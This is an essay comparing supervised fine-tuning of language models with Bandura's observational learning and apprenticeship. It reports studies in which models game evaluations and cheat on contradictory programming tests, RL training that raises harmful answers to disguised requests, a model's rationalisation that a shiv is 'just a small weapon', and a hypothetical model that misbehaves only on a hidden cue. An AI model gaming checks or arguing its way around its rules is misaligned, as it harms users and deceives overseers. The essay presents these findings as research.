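# Supervised Fine-Tuning on Demonstrations Compared with Observational Learning and Apprenticeship

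## What does a model learn from when it is fine-tuned on demonstrations?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one stage in training AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect example conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want, then adjust a language model to make it more likely to produce the assistant's responses. Each example is a demonstration, and the person or AI model that produces it is the demonstrator.

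People learn by copying too. Albert Bandura's social learning theory describes how people learn by watching others. In overimitation, learners, especially children, copy even the parts of an action that visibly do nothing to achieve its goal. In an apprenticeship, a novice learns a trade by working alongside someone who already practises it. For both people and language models, the question is whether copying a demonstrator's behaviour passes on the demonstrator's values or only their manner. For a language model, the answer depends first on what SFT gives it to learn from.

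### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model through a huge corpus of books, articles, code and forum threads. They repeatedly adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that did come next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why such a simple task produces so much ability. A model needs the algorithm for long multiplication to predict the rest of a worked solution to 347 × 28. To continue a story about two former colleagues who are after the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants. The paper uses the term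 "persona" for a character that a model can simulate in this way, with its own traits and aims.

A base model is one that has only been through pretraining. It continues text, and it treats an instruction as more text to continue, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with a small open model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both outputs contained the fact, but a user would recognise only the second as an answer.

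A base model can act as a rudimentary assistant if it is given examples. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which developers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the model continued the pattern. SFT changes the model's parameters so that it responds as an assistant without the samples.

The model learns from comparatively little data during fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI. For the larger model, pretraining and two short stages that refine the base model took about 47 days, and everything after that took about nine. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the smaller model used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training,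 the collective name for the later stages, a ratio of roughly 130 to one. The SFT stage itself has 2.1 million examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe. They include 227,579 examples of tool use and 186,345 of Python algorithms, so a good part of SFT demonstrates how to carry out a task and shows the assistant's character only incidentally. The imbalance between pretraining and post-training makes the superficial alignment hypothesis somewhat appealing. This is the claim that a model gains its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use.

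Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows SFT. The model produces its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, a model closely related to ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the score. Newer methods add tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

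According to Lambert, SFT trains a model token by token towards one particular response, while RL trains it on whole responses and also marks some as ones to avoid. Demonstrations don't show the model which responses to avoid. But Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn* that RL has nothing worth reinforcing if the model never produces a good response. Demonstrations can supply responses that the model would not have found by itself.

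### The objective, and what it leaves out

Let x stand for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the demonstrated response. SFT adjusts the parameters to minimise

L = − Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where the sum runs over the response tokens, from t = 1 to T, and p is the probability the model gives to each token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the objective in this form and add it up over all the examples in the dataset. L is the loss. A token to which the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing to it, and an unlikely token adds a lot.

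Pretraining uses the same formula. SFT uses different data, and developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model still reads the prompt but isn't trained to write users' messages. In a longer conversation, developers also have to decide which of the assistant's turns to count. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two variants of one model. The variant that answers directly was trained on every assistant turn, while the variant that reasons first was trained only on the final turn and its reasoning trace, the intermediate steps written before the answer.

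To see how the sum behaves, suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the demonstrated response is a short apology and a no, three tokens in total.

| Demonstrated token | Probability the model gives it | Contribution to the loss, −log p |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| no | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 2.41 |

The sum weights each token by how unlikely the model found it, with no separate weight for importance. "Sorry" is a courtesy, while "no" decides what the patient does next, but "no" contributes more only because the model gave it a lower probability. If the two probabilities were swapped, the total would still be 2.41, and "Sorry" would be the larger term. The size of the correction also depends on probability. The model gives each token a score before it computes probabilities, and the pressure to raise the demonstrated token's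 score is 1 − p, which is 0.5 for "Sorry", 0.8 for "no" and 0.1 for the full stop.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) restates the objective in terms of a target distribution, which at each position gives probability 1 to the demonstrated token and 0 to every other. This shows a further gap, because the loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. In the example, the model has 0.8 of its probability left over at the second position. The loss there is 1.61 whether the model places all of that 0.8 on "never", which would have served the patient just as well, or on "yes", which could have been dangerous.

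The loss also has no term for the demonstrator's reasons. It would be the same whether those three tokens came from a pharmacist who knows that the two medicines interact or from a contractor whose guidelines say to answer no whenever in doubt.

Some developers change how much each token counts. Wang and colleagues divide the sum by the length of the response (2.41 becomes 0.80), which keeps long responses from dominating short ones but still weights the tokens within a response equally. Shi and colleagues worried that this equal weighting lets a long reasoning trace outweigh the few tokens of the answer. When they counted only the answer tokens, accuracy rose clearly in four of the five models they tried and stayed about level in the fifth. But on a set of school mathematics problems, one model kept to the required layout 99.8% of the time after training on whole responses and only 59.1%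 after training on answers alone. Their remedy was to train on the whole response first and then on the answer. These problems had correct answers that a script could pick out, whereas nobody can identify so precisely which token carries a demonstrator's honesty.

A model may still learn something about why the demonstrator gave a particular response. If the demonstrator writes the reasons out, they become more tokens for the model to predict. And because all responses depend on the same parameters, an update that makes "no" more likely in one response will also change others, in ways the training objective does not specify. Marks and colleagues think the pattern of those changes depends on what sort of character would have given the demonstrated response. This claim about how models generalise needs experimental support, because the objective is equally compatible with a model that only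 learns to say sorry.

### Who writes the demonstrations

The demonstrators for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI chose them with a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The SFT dataset had about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of the contractors who produced the data, the researchers who wrote the instructions, and the OpenAI customers who sent in many of the prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time when they compared responses.

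During training, the researchers put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and explained that this was what they really cared about. A model that copied the training data perfectly would therefore still not have had the researchers' values, because the data followed an order of priorities that they did not regard as final.

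ChatGPT's demonstrations were openly performed. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the AI assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI also noted that such demonstrations can mislead the model because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, while trainers write from their own knowledge. If a trainer confidently states a fact the model hasn't learned, the model can learn to sound confident without the trainer's grounds for confidence.

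AI models now do much of this writing. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release, human-written datasets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results, but he says large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. The Olmo 3 team, for instance, gathered prompts from existing collections and had models generate the reasoning traces.

An AI demonstrator often works under instructions that the learner never sees. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) wrote short constitutions for the open model gpt-oss-20b, each with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses over six European ones. They put a constitution in the developer message, which comes before the user's question, and had gpt-oss-20b answer questions to which the rules applied. They kept the answers that followed the constitution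 and deleted the developer message before training, so the learner saw the questions and answers but not the instructions behind them.

The demonstrator in this case did not have the preference it demonstrated. Without the instructions, gpt-oss-20b rarely picked the listed cheese or the American company, but after the full training, the new models almost always did. This change cannot be attributed to SFT alone, since the researchers also trained on documents describing the rules and finished with RL that rewarded following them. Still, the preference cannot have come from the demonstrator's own inclinations, because learner and demonstrator started out as the same model.

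Other training methods use the same technique. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a teacher model answers with a constitution in its context, the student answers without it, and training favours the teacher's answers over the student's. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the teacher is the student's own base model, prompted with a description of a named character that includes an instruction not to disclose the character's traits. Neither method is plain SFT, but both make the teacher's assigned role the student's default.

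"The demonstrator's values" could therefore mean the values of the writer, who may be a bored contractor or a model with no view on the topic; the values in the guidelines or constitution, which belong to whoever drafted them; or the values of the character the writer is playing, a patient and honest assistant. When a parent teaches a child, these often coincide, or at least the child may assume that they do. In SFT they routinely differ. Developers usually hope to pass on the character's values, and the writer's mostly don't matter unless they affect the text.

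### Manner, value and three tests

Manner is the part of behaviour, such as tone, format and phrasing, that could change without changing what someone chooses. A value is a disposition to choose some things over others that holds in unfamiliar situations and when acting on it means giving something up. Because this definition is about behaviour, we can apply it to a model without assuming anything about whether the model feels or wants things.

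Manner and choice are not always easy to separate. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One bluntly tells the user to stop overthinking it, while the other warmly calls the reaction normal. The replies differ mostly in manner, but only the warm one suggests picking out the one or two points that matter most. Real demonstrations mix manner and choice in the same way, so a learner that has seen only the mixture could have picked up either.

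*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates a person's values from the surface features that accompany them. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant might conclude that the patient wants explanations, or that the patient wants family doctors. In the study, models first saw a series of choices in which a value always went with a surface feature. For example, the user might prefer options that avoid harm and use formal language over options that promote justice and use informal language. The researchers then swapped the pairings, so that avoiding harm came with informal language, and asked what the user would choose. Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models saw the examples in the prompt and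 were not fine-tuned, and they were predicting somebody else's choices, so the result is weak evidence about what SFT does to a model's own dispositions. But the design still applies to SFT, because testing whether a learner has picked up a demonstrator's value requires cases where the value and the surface feature predict different choices.

The definition of a value suggests three tests of what a model has learned:

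- Does the disposition carry over to new domains, unlike those in the demonstrations?
- Does it hold when it is costly? For a model, a cost can be a failed task, a lower score or a refusal that the user does not want.
- Does it survive further training, including training that rewards something else?

No single test is enough to show that a model has learned more than manner. A habit of opening with "Certainly!" is only manner, yet it might carry over to every domain and survive a great deal of further training.

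The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained had mixed results. They applied the rule against gaming evaluations to short written tasks whose prompts reveal the grading method, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful", and exploited the grading less often than the original gpt-oss-20b. But they cheated about as often as the original on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only cheating can pass them. The programming tasks are less like the training questions, and being honest on them also means giving up more, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two differences explains the result.

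For the third test, the researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of RL. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were close to the original model. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was delayed about as much, so the delay is poor evidence that the models had learned a value against harm. On a separate test, the character-trained models' rate of lying barely rose compared with the original model's. In 92% of cases, the character-trained models' reasoning before a harmful answer included an argument that the rules did not cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model after the same RL was 34%.

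## How do people learn by watching, according to Bandura?

Albert Bandura (1925–2021), a psychologist at Stanford University, argued that people can learn a new behaviour just by watching it, without practising it and without a reward. The best-known earlier theory, which Neal Miller and John Dollard published in 1941, required both. They held that a child learns to imitate by copying someone's action and then receiving a reward for it. In their experiments, a demonstrator went to one of two boxes, and the observer found a reward by going to the same one. Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, replied that a light would have done the demonstrator's job equally well. The observers already knew how to get to a box, so the experiments could not explain how anyone acquires an action they have never performed. (Bandura's own word for a demonstrator was "model", meaning someone to copy, and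 he called learning of this kind "modelling".)

### The Bobo doll experiment

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, tested 36 boys and 36 girls from Stanford's nursery school, with an average age of four years and four months. Twenty-four children watched an aggressive adult, 24 watched a calm one and 24 watched nobody. The researchers matched the three groups using ratings by the experimenter and a teacher of how aggressive each child usually was.

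Each child sat in one corner of a room making pictures with potato prints and stickers. Nobody told the child to watch the adult in the opposite corner, who had a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot inflatable doll called Bobo. The calm adult built things and ignored the doll. The aggressive adult began attacking the doll after about a minute. Children punch inflatable dolls anyway, so the adult also did things that a child was unlikely to invent: sitting on the doll and punching its nose, hitting its head with the mallet, and tossing it in the air and kicking it about the room, while shouting "Sock him in the nose" and "Pow".

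After ten minutes, the experimenter took the child to a room away from the main nursery building. On the way, she let the child start playing with some attractive toys, then said she was keeping them for other children. She did this to all 72 children so that each had some reason to be aggressive. The child then spent 20 minutes with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons, a tea set and other toys, while observers behind a one-way mirror scored the child's behavior in every five-second interval. The table gives the mean scores, averaged over boys and girls and over male and female demonstrators.

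| Behaviour | Watched an aggressive adult | Watched a calm adult | Watched nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied physical aggression | 12.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Copied aggressive phrases | 8.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Punching the doll | 13.4 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Other physical and verbal aggression | 20.7 | 14.3 | 15.4 |

Of the 24 children who had watched an aggressive adult, 22 performed some of the adult's unusual acts, while about 70% of the other children performed none. A third of the children who had watched an aggressive adult also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", which no other child did. Boys who had watched a man copied the most physical aggression, with a mean score of 25.8, compared with 7.2 for girls who had watched a man.

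The last two rows are more relevant to whether the children learned a manner of acting or a value. Children punched the doll about as much after watching an aggressive adult as after watching nobody. Those who had watched the adult were somewhat more aggressive in ways of their own, such as shouting at other toys, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had taken on a general liking for aggression, it should have appeared here. They clearly learned particular acts and phrases, but with 24 children in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in disposition.

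Bandura and colleagues recorded children's opinions about what they saw. One boy said of the male demonstrator, "Al's a good socker, he beat up Bobo. I want to sock like Al." The woman behaved the same way, but a comment about her was "That's not the way for a lady to behave."

### What a child learns and what it chooses to do

In 1965, Bandura published an experiment that separated learning an action from performing it. He showed 66 children one of three versions of a film in which an adult attacked a Bobo doll. In one version, a second adult praised the attacker and gave him sweets. In another, the second adult scolded and hit him. In the third, the attack had no consequences. According to a chart caption from the textbook publisher Macmillan, the experimenters then left each child in a room with the doll and no instructions. *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas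 at El Paso, reports that the children who had seen the attacker punished were less aggressive towards the doll than those in the other two groups.

Then the experimenters offered stickers and juice for every action the child could reproduce, and the difference between the groups disappeared. All the children had seen the same attack, and those who then saw it punished had evidently learned as much of it as the rest, but had shown less of it before the reward was offered. Bandura concluded that reward and punishment, whether experienced or observed, affect whether people perform an action but are not necessary for learning it. This test probably underestimates learning, since a child may remember an action but be unable to perform it or have little interest in the reward.

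Watching others can also release behaviour that a person already knows. Bandura described patients who dreaded some activity and became able to do it, to varying degrees, after repeatedly seeing other people do it without harm. A 1963 experiment compared demonstrators who were live, on film, or dressed as a cartoon cat on film. In a reading reprinted by the online course provider Alison, Bandura reported that the cartoon taught children fewer of the specific aggressive acts but weakened their restraint just as much. Children who become more aggressive after watching may therefore have learned something new, or they may have decided that something they already knew was now acceptable.

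### Objections to the experiments

Bobo dolls are toys made for hitting, and hitting one hurts nobody, so a child who does so may only be joining in a game. The psychologist Guy Cumberbatch reported in 1990 that children who were new to the doll were up to five times as likely to imitate the adult as children who had come across one before. The narrator of *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, Macmillan's film about the experiments, replies that researchers test learning on simulated targets, just as they would test bombardiers without asking them to bomb San Francisco. That is a fair defence of the claim about learning, but it doesn't support the claim that the children had become more willing to hurt someone, because a bombardier's practice score doesn't show whether he wants to drop bombs. The 1961 scores are a better answer to the suspicion that the doll itself caused the behaviour. Children who had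 watched no one still punched the doll freely, but they rarely performed the odd acts that the adult had added.

The 1961 test also came within minutes of the demonstration. ShortCutsTV's teaching handout *Bandura, Ross & Ross (1961) then and now* (2011) contrasts it with a 2009 study by Bartlett and colleagues. That study measured aggression partly by how much hot sauce people would give to someone who dislikes spicy food, and found that the effect of violent videos wore off very quickly. But a person can still remember aggressive acts after an aggressive mood has passed. David Hicks found in 1965 that children could still reproduce some of a filmed demonstrator's acts six months after seeing them once.

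A harder objection to answer is that the children were doing what they thought the adults wanted. In 1961, the experimenter who had invited the aggressive adult to join in also stayed in the test room, because some children would not remain there alone. Grant Noble wrote in 1975 that a child arriving at a laboratory for a similar study said, "Look, Mummy, there's the doll we have to hit." Bandura and colleagues accepted that children might take an adult's attack on the doll as a sign that aggression is allowed, but pointed out that permission alone would not lead them to the same peculiar acts and phrases. Obedience is not a flaw in the 1965 test with juice, because the experimenters were openly asking the children to show what they knew. It is still a problem if the free play is treated as a measure of what the children wanted to do.

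### Attention, retention, reproduction and motivation

Bandura's theory divides learning by observation into four processes. If any one of them fails, the observer will not reproduce what the demonstrator did.

The first process is attention. People learn most thoroughly from those they spend time with, and Bandura remarked that members of a delinquent gang and members of a Quaker group have very different opportunities to learn aggression. Within a group, people watch those whose behaviour gets results and those they find attractive. They can also watch closely but notice the wrong things.

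Observers must then remember what they noticed, as mental images or, more efficiently, in words. Someone who watches another person walk through a maze can store the right and left turns as RLRRL, and will reproduce the route more accurately this way than from a mental picture. Rehearsing the behavior also helps observers remember it, even if they only imagine doing it.

In reproduction, the observer performs the action by combining skills they already have. A young child may know from watching exactly how to drive a car but be too short to work the controls. Golfers and swimmers cannot see their own movements, so they must rely on feel or on what onlookers tell them to correct their mistakes. The children in the 1965 experiment reproduced far fewer of the attacker's words than of his actions, and Murphy suggests in *Bandura's Bobo Doll Studies* that their limited verbal skills were part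 of the reason.

Motivation determines whether the observer performs the action. It can also help with learning the action, because people who expect an action to be useful watch it more carefully and rehearse it more. But Bandura did not think a promised reward was necessary for learning. Children who watched television in a darkened room, with nothing else to look at, later imitated what they had seen just as well whether or not the researchers had promised a reward for correct imitation.

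Observation may also change what people want. *Cultural Incentive Learning* describes an experiment in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for correct answers, which did not improve their performance. They then saw other children their age receive the discs, but not what those children had done to get them. On the next task, the discs did improve performance. The paper interprets this as the children inferring that their peers wanted the discs and coming to want them too. This is closer to passing on a value than anything in the Bobo doll experiments, but an interest in discs that lasts for one more task is much weaker than a disposition that holds when it requires sacrifice.

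### Learning a rule from examples

Bandura argued that people can extract a rule from varied examples and apply it to situations that no demonstrator has shown them, which he later called abstract modelling. In one kind of experiment, an adult makes up passive sentences from a list of nouns. After the adult leaves, a child makes up sentences from a different list. The child cannot repeat the adult's sentences, so any rise in passives must come from something more general. Young children with no formal knowledge of grammar did use more passives. Bandura wrote that such children behave much as the demonstrator would be inclined to in the new situation. Developers hope for the same result when they fine-tune a model on demonstrations.

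In 1963, Bandura and Frederick McDonald tested whether hearing an adult's moral judgements could change how children make their own. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget had found that younger children tend to judge a misdeed by the damage and older ones by the intention. In his best-known example, a child hears about one boy who breaks fifteen cups by accident and another who breaks a single cup while stealing jam, then says which boy is naughtier. Bandura and McDonald established which way each child leaned and tried to shift the child in the opposite direction. Some children heard an adult give the opposite kind of judgement and received approval when they agreed. Others heard the adult but received no approval for agreeing. A third group heard no adult and received approval whenever they judged against their usual leaning. Afterwards the children judged new stories without the adult.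 Those who had heard an adult changed their judgements substantially, with or without approval, while approval alone had much less effect.

The method could move children toward judging by intention or away from it, which started the dispute. In Piaget's theory, judging by intention comes from a better understanding of other people, so a child who has reached it should not slip back after one session with an adult. Bandura took the reversals as evidence against the theory of stages. Piaget's defenders could reply that the change was too shallow to count. Each story offers only two answers, so a child can learn to pick whoever broke more cups without changing their mind about blame. Philip Cowan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1969 and added a second test two weeks later. They found the shift again but doubted that either theory explained it well. Bandura simply listed their study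 beside his own as a successful change in moral judgement.

Testing children on more stories of the same kind cannot show whether the change was shallow. In 1961, the psychologist Jan Smedslund used a more demanding test of children's understanding that a lump of clay weighs the same after it changes shape. He secretly removed some clay, so that the scales seemed to contradict the principle. Children who had learned the principle through his training gave it up, but some who had worked it out themselves insisted that a piece must be missing. A comparable test for moral judgement would ask children for their reasons, or have another adult argue with them.

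### The four processes in SFT

In SFT, the developers do most of what Bandura meant by attention. A child chooses whom to watch, but developers choose which conversations a language model receives and which tokens count towards the loss. The loss doesn't depend on who wrote a token, so nothing corresponds to a demonstrator's prestige. The model's architecture also has a component called attention, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. This component influences which features of a prompt the model connects with the response, so a model can still rely on the wrong features of well-chosen data.

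In SFT, retention is the change to the model's parameters. The model keeps no separate record of each demonstration, and later training can alter the same parameters again. Developers often train on a dataset more than once, which is a little like rehearsal. A person who memorizes a route as RLRRL makes up that code, but in SFT any explicit summary of the steps, such as a reasoning trace, has to be in the demonstration already.

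In a language model, reproduction is sampling, in which the model draws a next token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The component skills come mainly from pretraining, and when they are missing the result resembles Bandura's child at the wheel. For example, OpenAI noticed during ChatGPT's early training that the model confidently stated facts it had not learned. The model does not sample during SFT, because all the text comes from the demonstrator. In this respect SFT closely resembles the Bobo doll experiment, where children learned before they had performed anything. RL is closer to Miller and Dollard's theory, in which the learner acts first and is rewarded afterwards. Bandura and colleagues objected to relying on reward: "Unless responses are emitted, however, they cannot be influenced." Wang and colleagues described the same limit on RL in language models.

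Motivation has no obvious counterpart in SFT. Suppose a training conversation contains an assistant that insults the user, a complaint from the user and then an apology. A child watching this exchange might learn the insult but decide never to use it. If developers train on every assistant turn, SFT makes the insult more likely after messages like the one before it and the apology more likely after complaints. The complaint doesn't discourage the insult, because the loss on the insult depends only on the text before it. Developers who want the model to learn only the apology have to leave the insult out of the loss. In Bandura's theory, the learner makes that choice. How much this difference weakens the comparison depends on how much human imitation relies on motives.

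### When a model can do something and usually doesn't

SFT cannot teach a model a response without also making that response more likely in similar contexts. But a trained model can have many abilities it rarely uses. In pretraining, it learns to continue insults, scams and bad medical advice, and SFT then makes those continuations unlikely in conversations with an assistant. In Bandura's terms, the model has learned the behaviour but does not perform it, like the children who saw the attacker punished.

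A low rate of some behaviour in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that a model is incapable of it. Bandura used juice and stickers to test what the children had learned, and researchers can test a model by changing the instructions, adding examples to the prompt, or training it a little further. For instance, a few sample conversations were enough to get a base model to act as an assistant. Khursheed and colleagues needed only a short run of RL before their original model answered most of the disguised harmful requests, which suggests that the training mostly released an existing ability. This evidence is weaker than Bandura's because RL changes the model's parameters and could have taught it something new, whereas the children were offered juice without seeing the film again.

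The reason for the low rate also matters. One model might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a harmful answer to any request, so the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 requests would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Another model might give harmful answers only when a request contains a particular cue, which appears in one request in every 1,000. Both have the same average rate, but only the second resembles Bandura's children, whose behaviour changed with the circumstances. Testers would miss the second model's harmful answers if they never included the cue.

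The juice test leaves unclear whether the children who had seen the man punished had learned a value against hitting. They held back in free play but imitated him once they were offered a reward. If they had held such a value, they should have kept holding back. But they had been asked to show what the man had done, and a child can do that without approving of him. The same uncertainty arises when a language model writes an insult because a user has asked for an example of one.

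## Is human imitation the same kind of process as fine-tuning?

Bandura placed motivation between seeing an action and performing it, but SFT has no such step. In 2025 two AI researchers, Steven Byrnes and Richard Sutton, argued that language models learn in a fundamentally different way from people and animals. If they are right, an experiment on children can't show by itself what a model learns from demonstrations, though it may still help researchers decide what to look for.

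### Turning observations into behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) describes pretraining as a "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour. When the next letter in the training text is an "a", training makes the model more likely to output an "a" in that context. For a person, observing and acting are separate. A child who watches someone wave sees an image, and the child's brain learns to predict what the scene will look like next. To wave back, the brain has to send commands to the arm muscles, and the image contained no such commands.

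Byrnes thinks people imitate each other because they want to, and that this desire, which may be unconscious, always goes back to the brain's own reward signals. Seeing someone take up skateboarding makes you more likely to try it if you admire them and less likely if you despise them. The SFT loss, however, raises the probability of the demonstrated token whoever wrote it. Developers who want a model to avoid a demonstrator's behaviour must arrange that themselves, for instance by giving low scores in RL to responses like that demonstrator's.

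Byrnes also imagines seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn some facts, such as where the queue leads, and would join it only if they already liked ice cream. Most people also feel some pull towards or away from what Ahmed is doing, because they care about fitting in. On this account, seeing what others do can change what people value only because they already have social drives.

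Byrnes thinks a language model doesn't need those drives. It copies behaviour directly, and picks up human-like desires and habits because they underlie the behaviour. This makes him fairly optimistic about the models of 2025. Nice behaviour in human writing seldom turns into callous betrayal when circumstances change, so a model that imitates the writing should mostly stay nice too. He expects this protection to weaken as RL determines more of what models do.

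The account of human motives is hard to test, because if the wish to imitate can be unconscious, any act of copying can count as evidence of it. Some human behaviour also looks more like an expectation turning into an action. Drivers under stress sometimes steer into the obstacle they are staring at, and it would be odd to say they wanted to. But Byrnes's main contrast still holds despite these cases, since people often watch something closely and don't copy it.

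### Why the argument extends to SFT

Byrnes writes about pretraining, but his point also applies to SFT because it uses the same loss. Each update makes the demonstrated response more likely without requiring a wish to imitate. The main difference is that users' messages don't count towards the loss in SFT, so developers choose which observations become behaviour.

SFT does have less to build from scratch. Byrnes illustrates this with guessed probabilities that a model asked for a difficult proof will produce a correct one: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL on human or AI feedback and 30% after RL on problems with checkable answers. Here, pretraining multiplies the probability by 10⁴⁷ and the later stages multiply it by 300. He concludes that the later stages mostly favour some of the patterns that pretraining has already produced. SFT fits this description too.

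The new behaviour also depends on the context in which the model learned it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models to accept false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. In one version, every training conversation began with an instruction saying the facts were false and the model must pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction after training, the model no longer treated the facts as true. Khursheed and colleagues instead deleted the constitution before training, and the preferences it described became the new model's default.

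Both results fit the objective, which trains the model to give a response after a particular prompt. Slocum and colleagues suggest that, because of the instruction to pretend, training changed a role the model was playing rather than its usual character. This idea is close to the personas of Marks and colleagues. Actors can also keep a role separate from their own opinions, but they know they are in a play, whereas a model trained without the instruction has nothing in its prompt to mark the behaviour as a role.

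### Sutton and Patel on whether animals imitate

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn from examples of a situation and what a person did in it, and that animals never receive such examples (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). Infants wave their hands, move their eyes and make noises, and nobody shows them which muscles to use. An infant may want to make the same sound as its mother, but hearing the sound gives it only a result to aim for, not a way to produce it. Sutton described two basic kinds of animal learning, predicting what will happen and finding out by trial and error how to control it. When Patel asked about school, Sutton answered that formal schooling comes late and is unique to people, and that squirrels manage without it.

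His point about infants shows that SFT is unusual because its demonstrations come in the same units as the model's actions. Bandura's golfers cannot see their own swing and have to work out how to match someone else's, but a model that reads the token "no" can output that same token. An equivalent demonstration for a child would have to supply the nerve signals for the movement.

Patel replied with an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait and finding the seal to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Nobody could reason all of this out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps with small adjustments, and the knowledge builds up over generations. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but called such imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". This was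 a concession, since he had said a few minutes earlier that animals have no basic learning process called imitation. The two still disagreed about how much imitation matters.

A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* suggests that the two were talking past each other, because Sutton's example of intelligence was a human infant and Patel's was someone doing science or engineering. That seems right, and Patel's example is closer to what SFT is for. Developers want a model to behave like a competent adult, and people learn that behavior partly from others. But an apprentice seal hunter is also corrected by going home hungry after a mistake. SFT includes no such correction, because its loss depends on whether the model matches the demonstrator, not on the consequences of its output.

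### Is imitation a short form of RL?

Patel (2025) returned to the argument a few days later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, claiming that imitation learning is continuous with RL. He treats each token as a very short episode in which the model guesses what comes next and is rewarded according to how accurate its guess was.

One way to check this is to let the model sample a single token and give it a reward of 1 if the token matches the demonstration and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward is then p, the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token. SFT raises that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, while training to increase the average reward raises it in proportion to p(1 − p).

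| Probability of the demonstrated token, p | Push from SFT, 1 − p | Average push from one-token RL, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Fine-tuning and RL push the model in the same direction, which supports Patel. But when the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of one in a thousand, fine-tuning's update is a thousand times larger. RL teaches the model almost nothing there because the model almost never tries the token. Bandura had made the same complaint about theories that relied on reward. In this comparison, the model continues text that the demonstrator wrote under both methods, whereas in ordinary RL it would continue its own text, including its mistakes.

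Patel accepts that rewarding a model for matching a person is also different from rewarding it for succeeding, but he thinks it matters more whether imitation helps the model learn from success later. As evidence that it does, he points out that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after RL, and that nobody knew how to train a model to do this by RL alone. He grants that imitation may not be necessary in the long run. The Go program AlphaGo started from human games, and its successor AlphaZero became stronger without them, though it used much more computing power.

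These are good reasons to think that imitation is useful for building AI, but they don't show that it is the same process as human imitation, and Patel doesn't claim they do. He says that people who learn from their culture are not predicting the next token, and that supervised learning may turn out to be to human cultural learning what planes are to birds. He also notes that evolution produced animals that pursue rewards and can choose to imitate, whereas developers start with a model that only imitates and then try to give it goals through RL.

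### Language models as imitation engines

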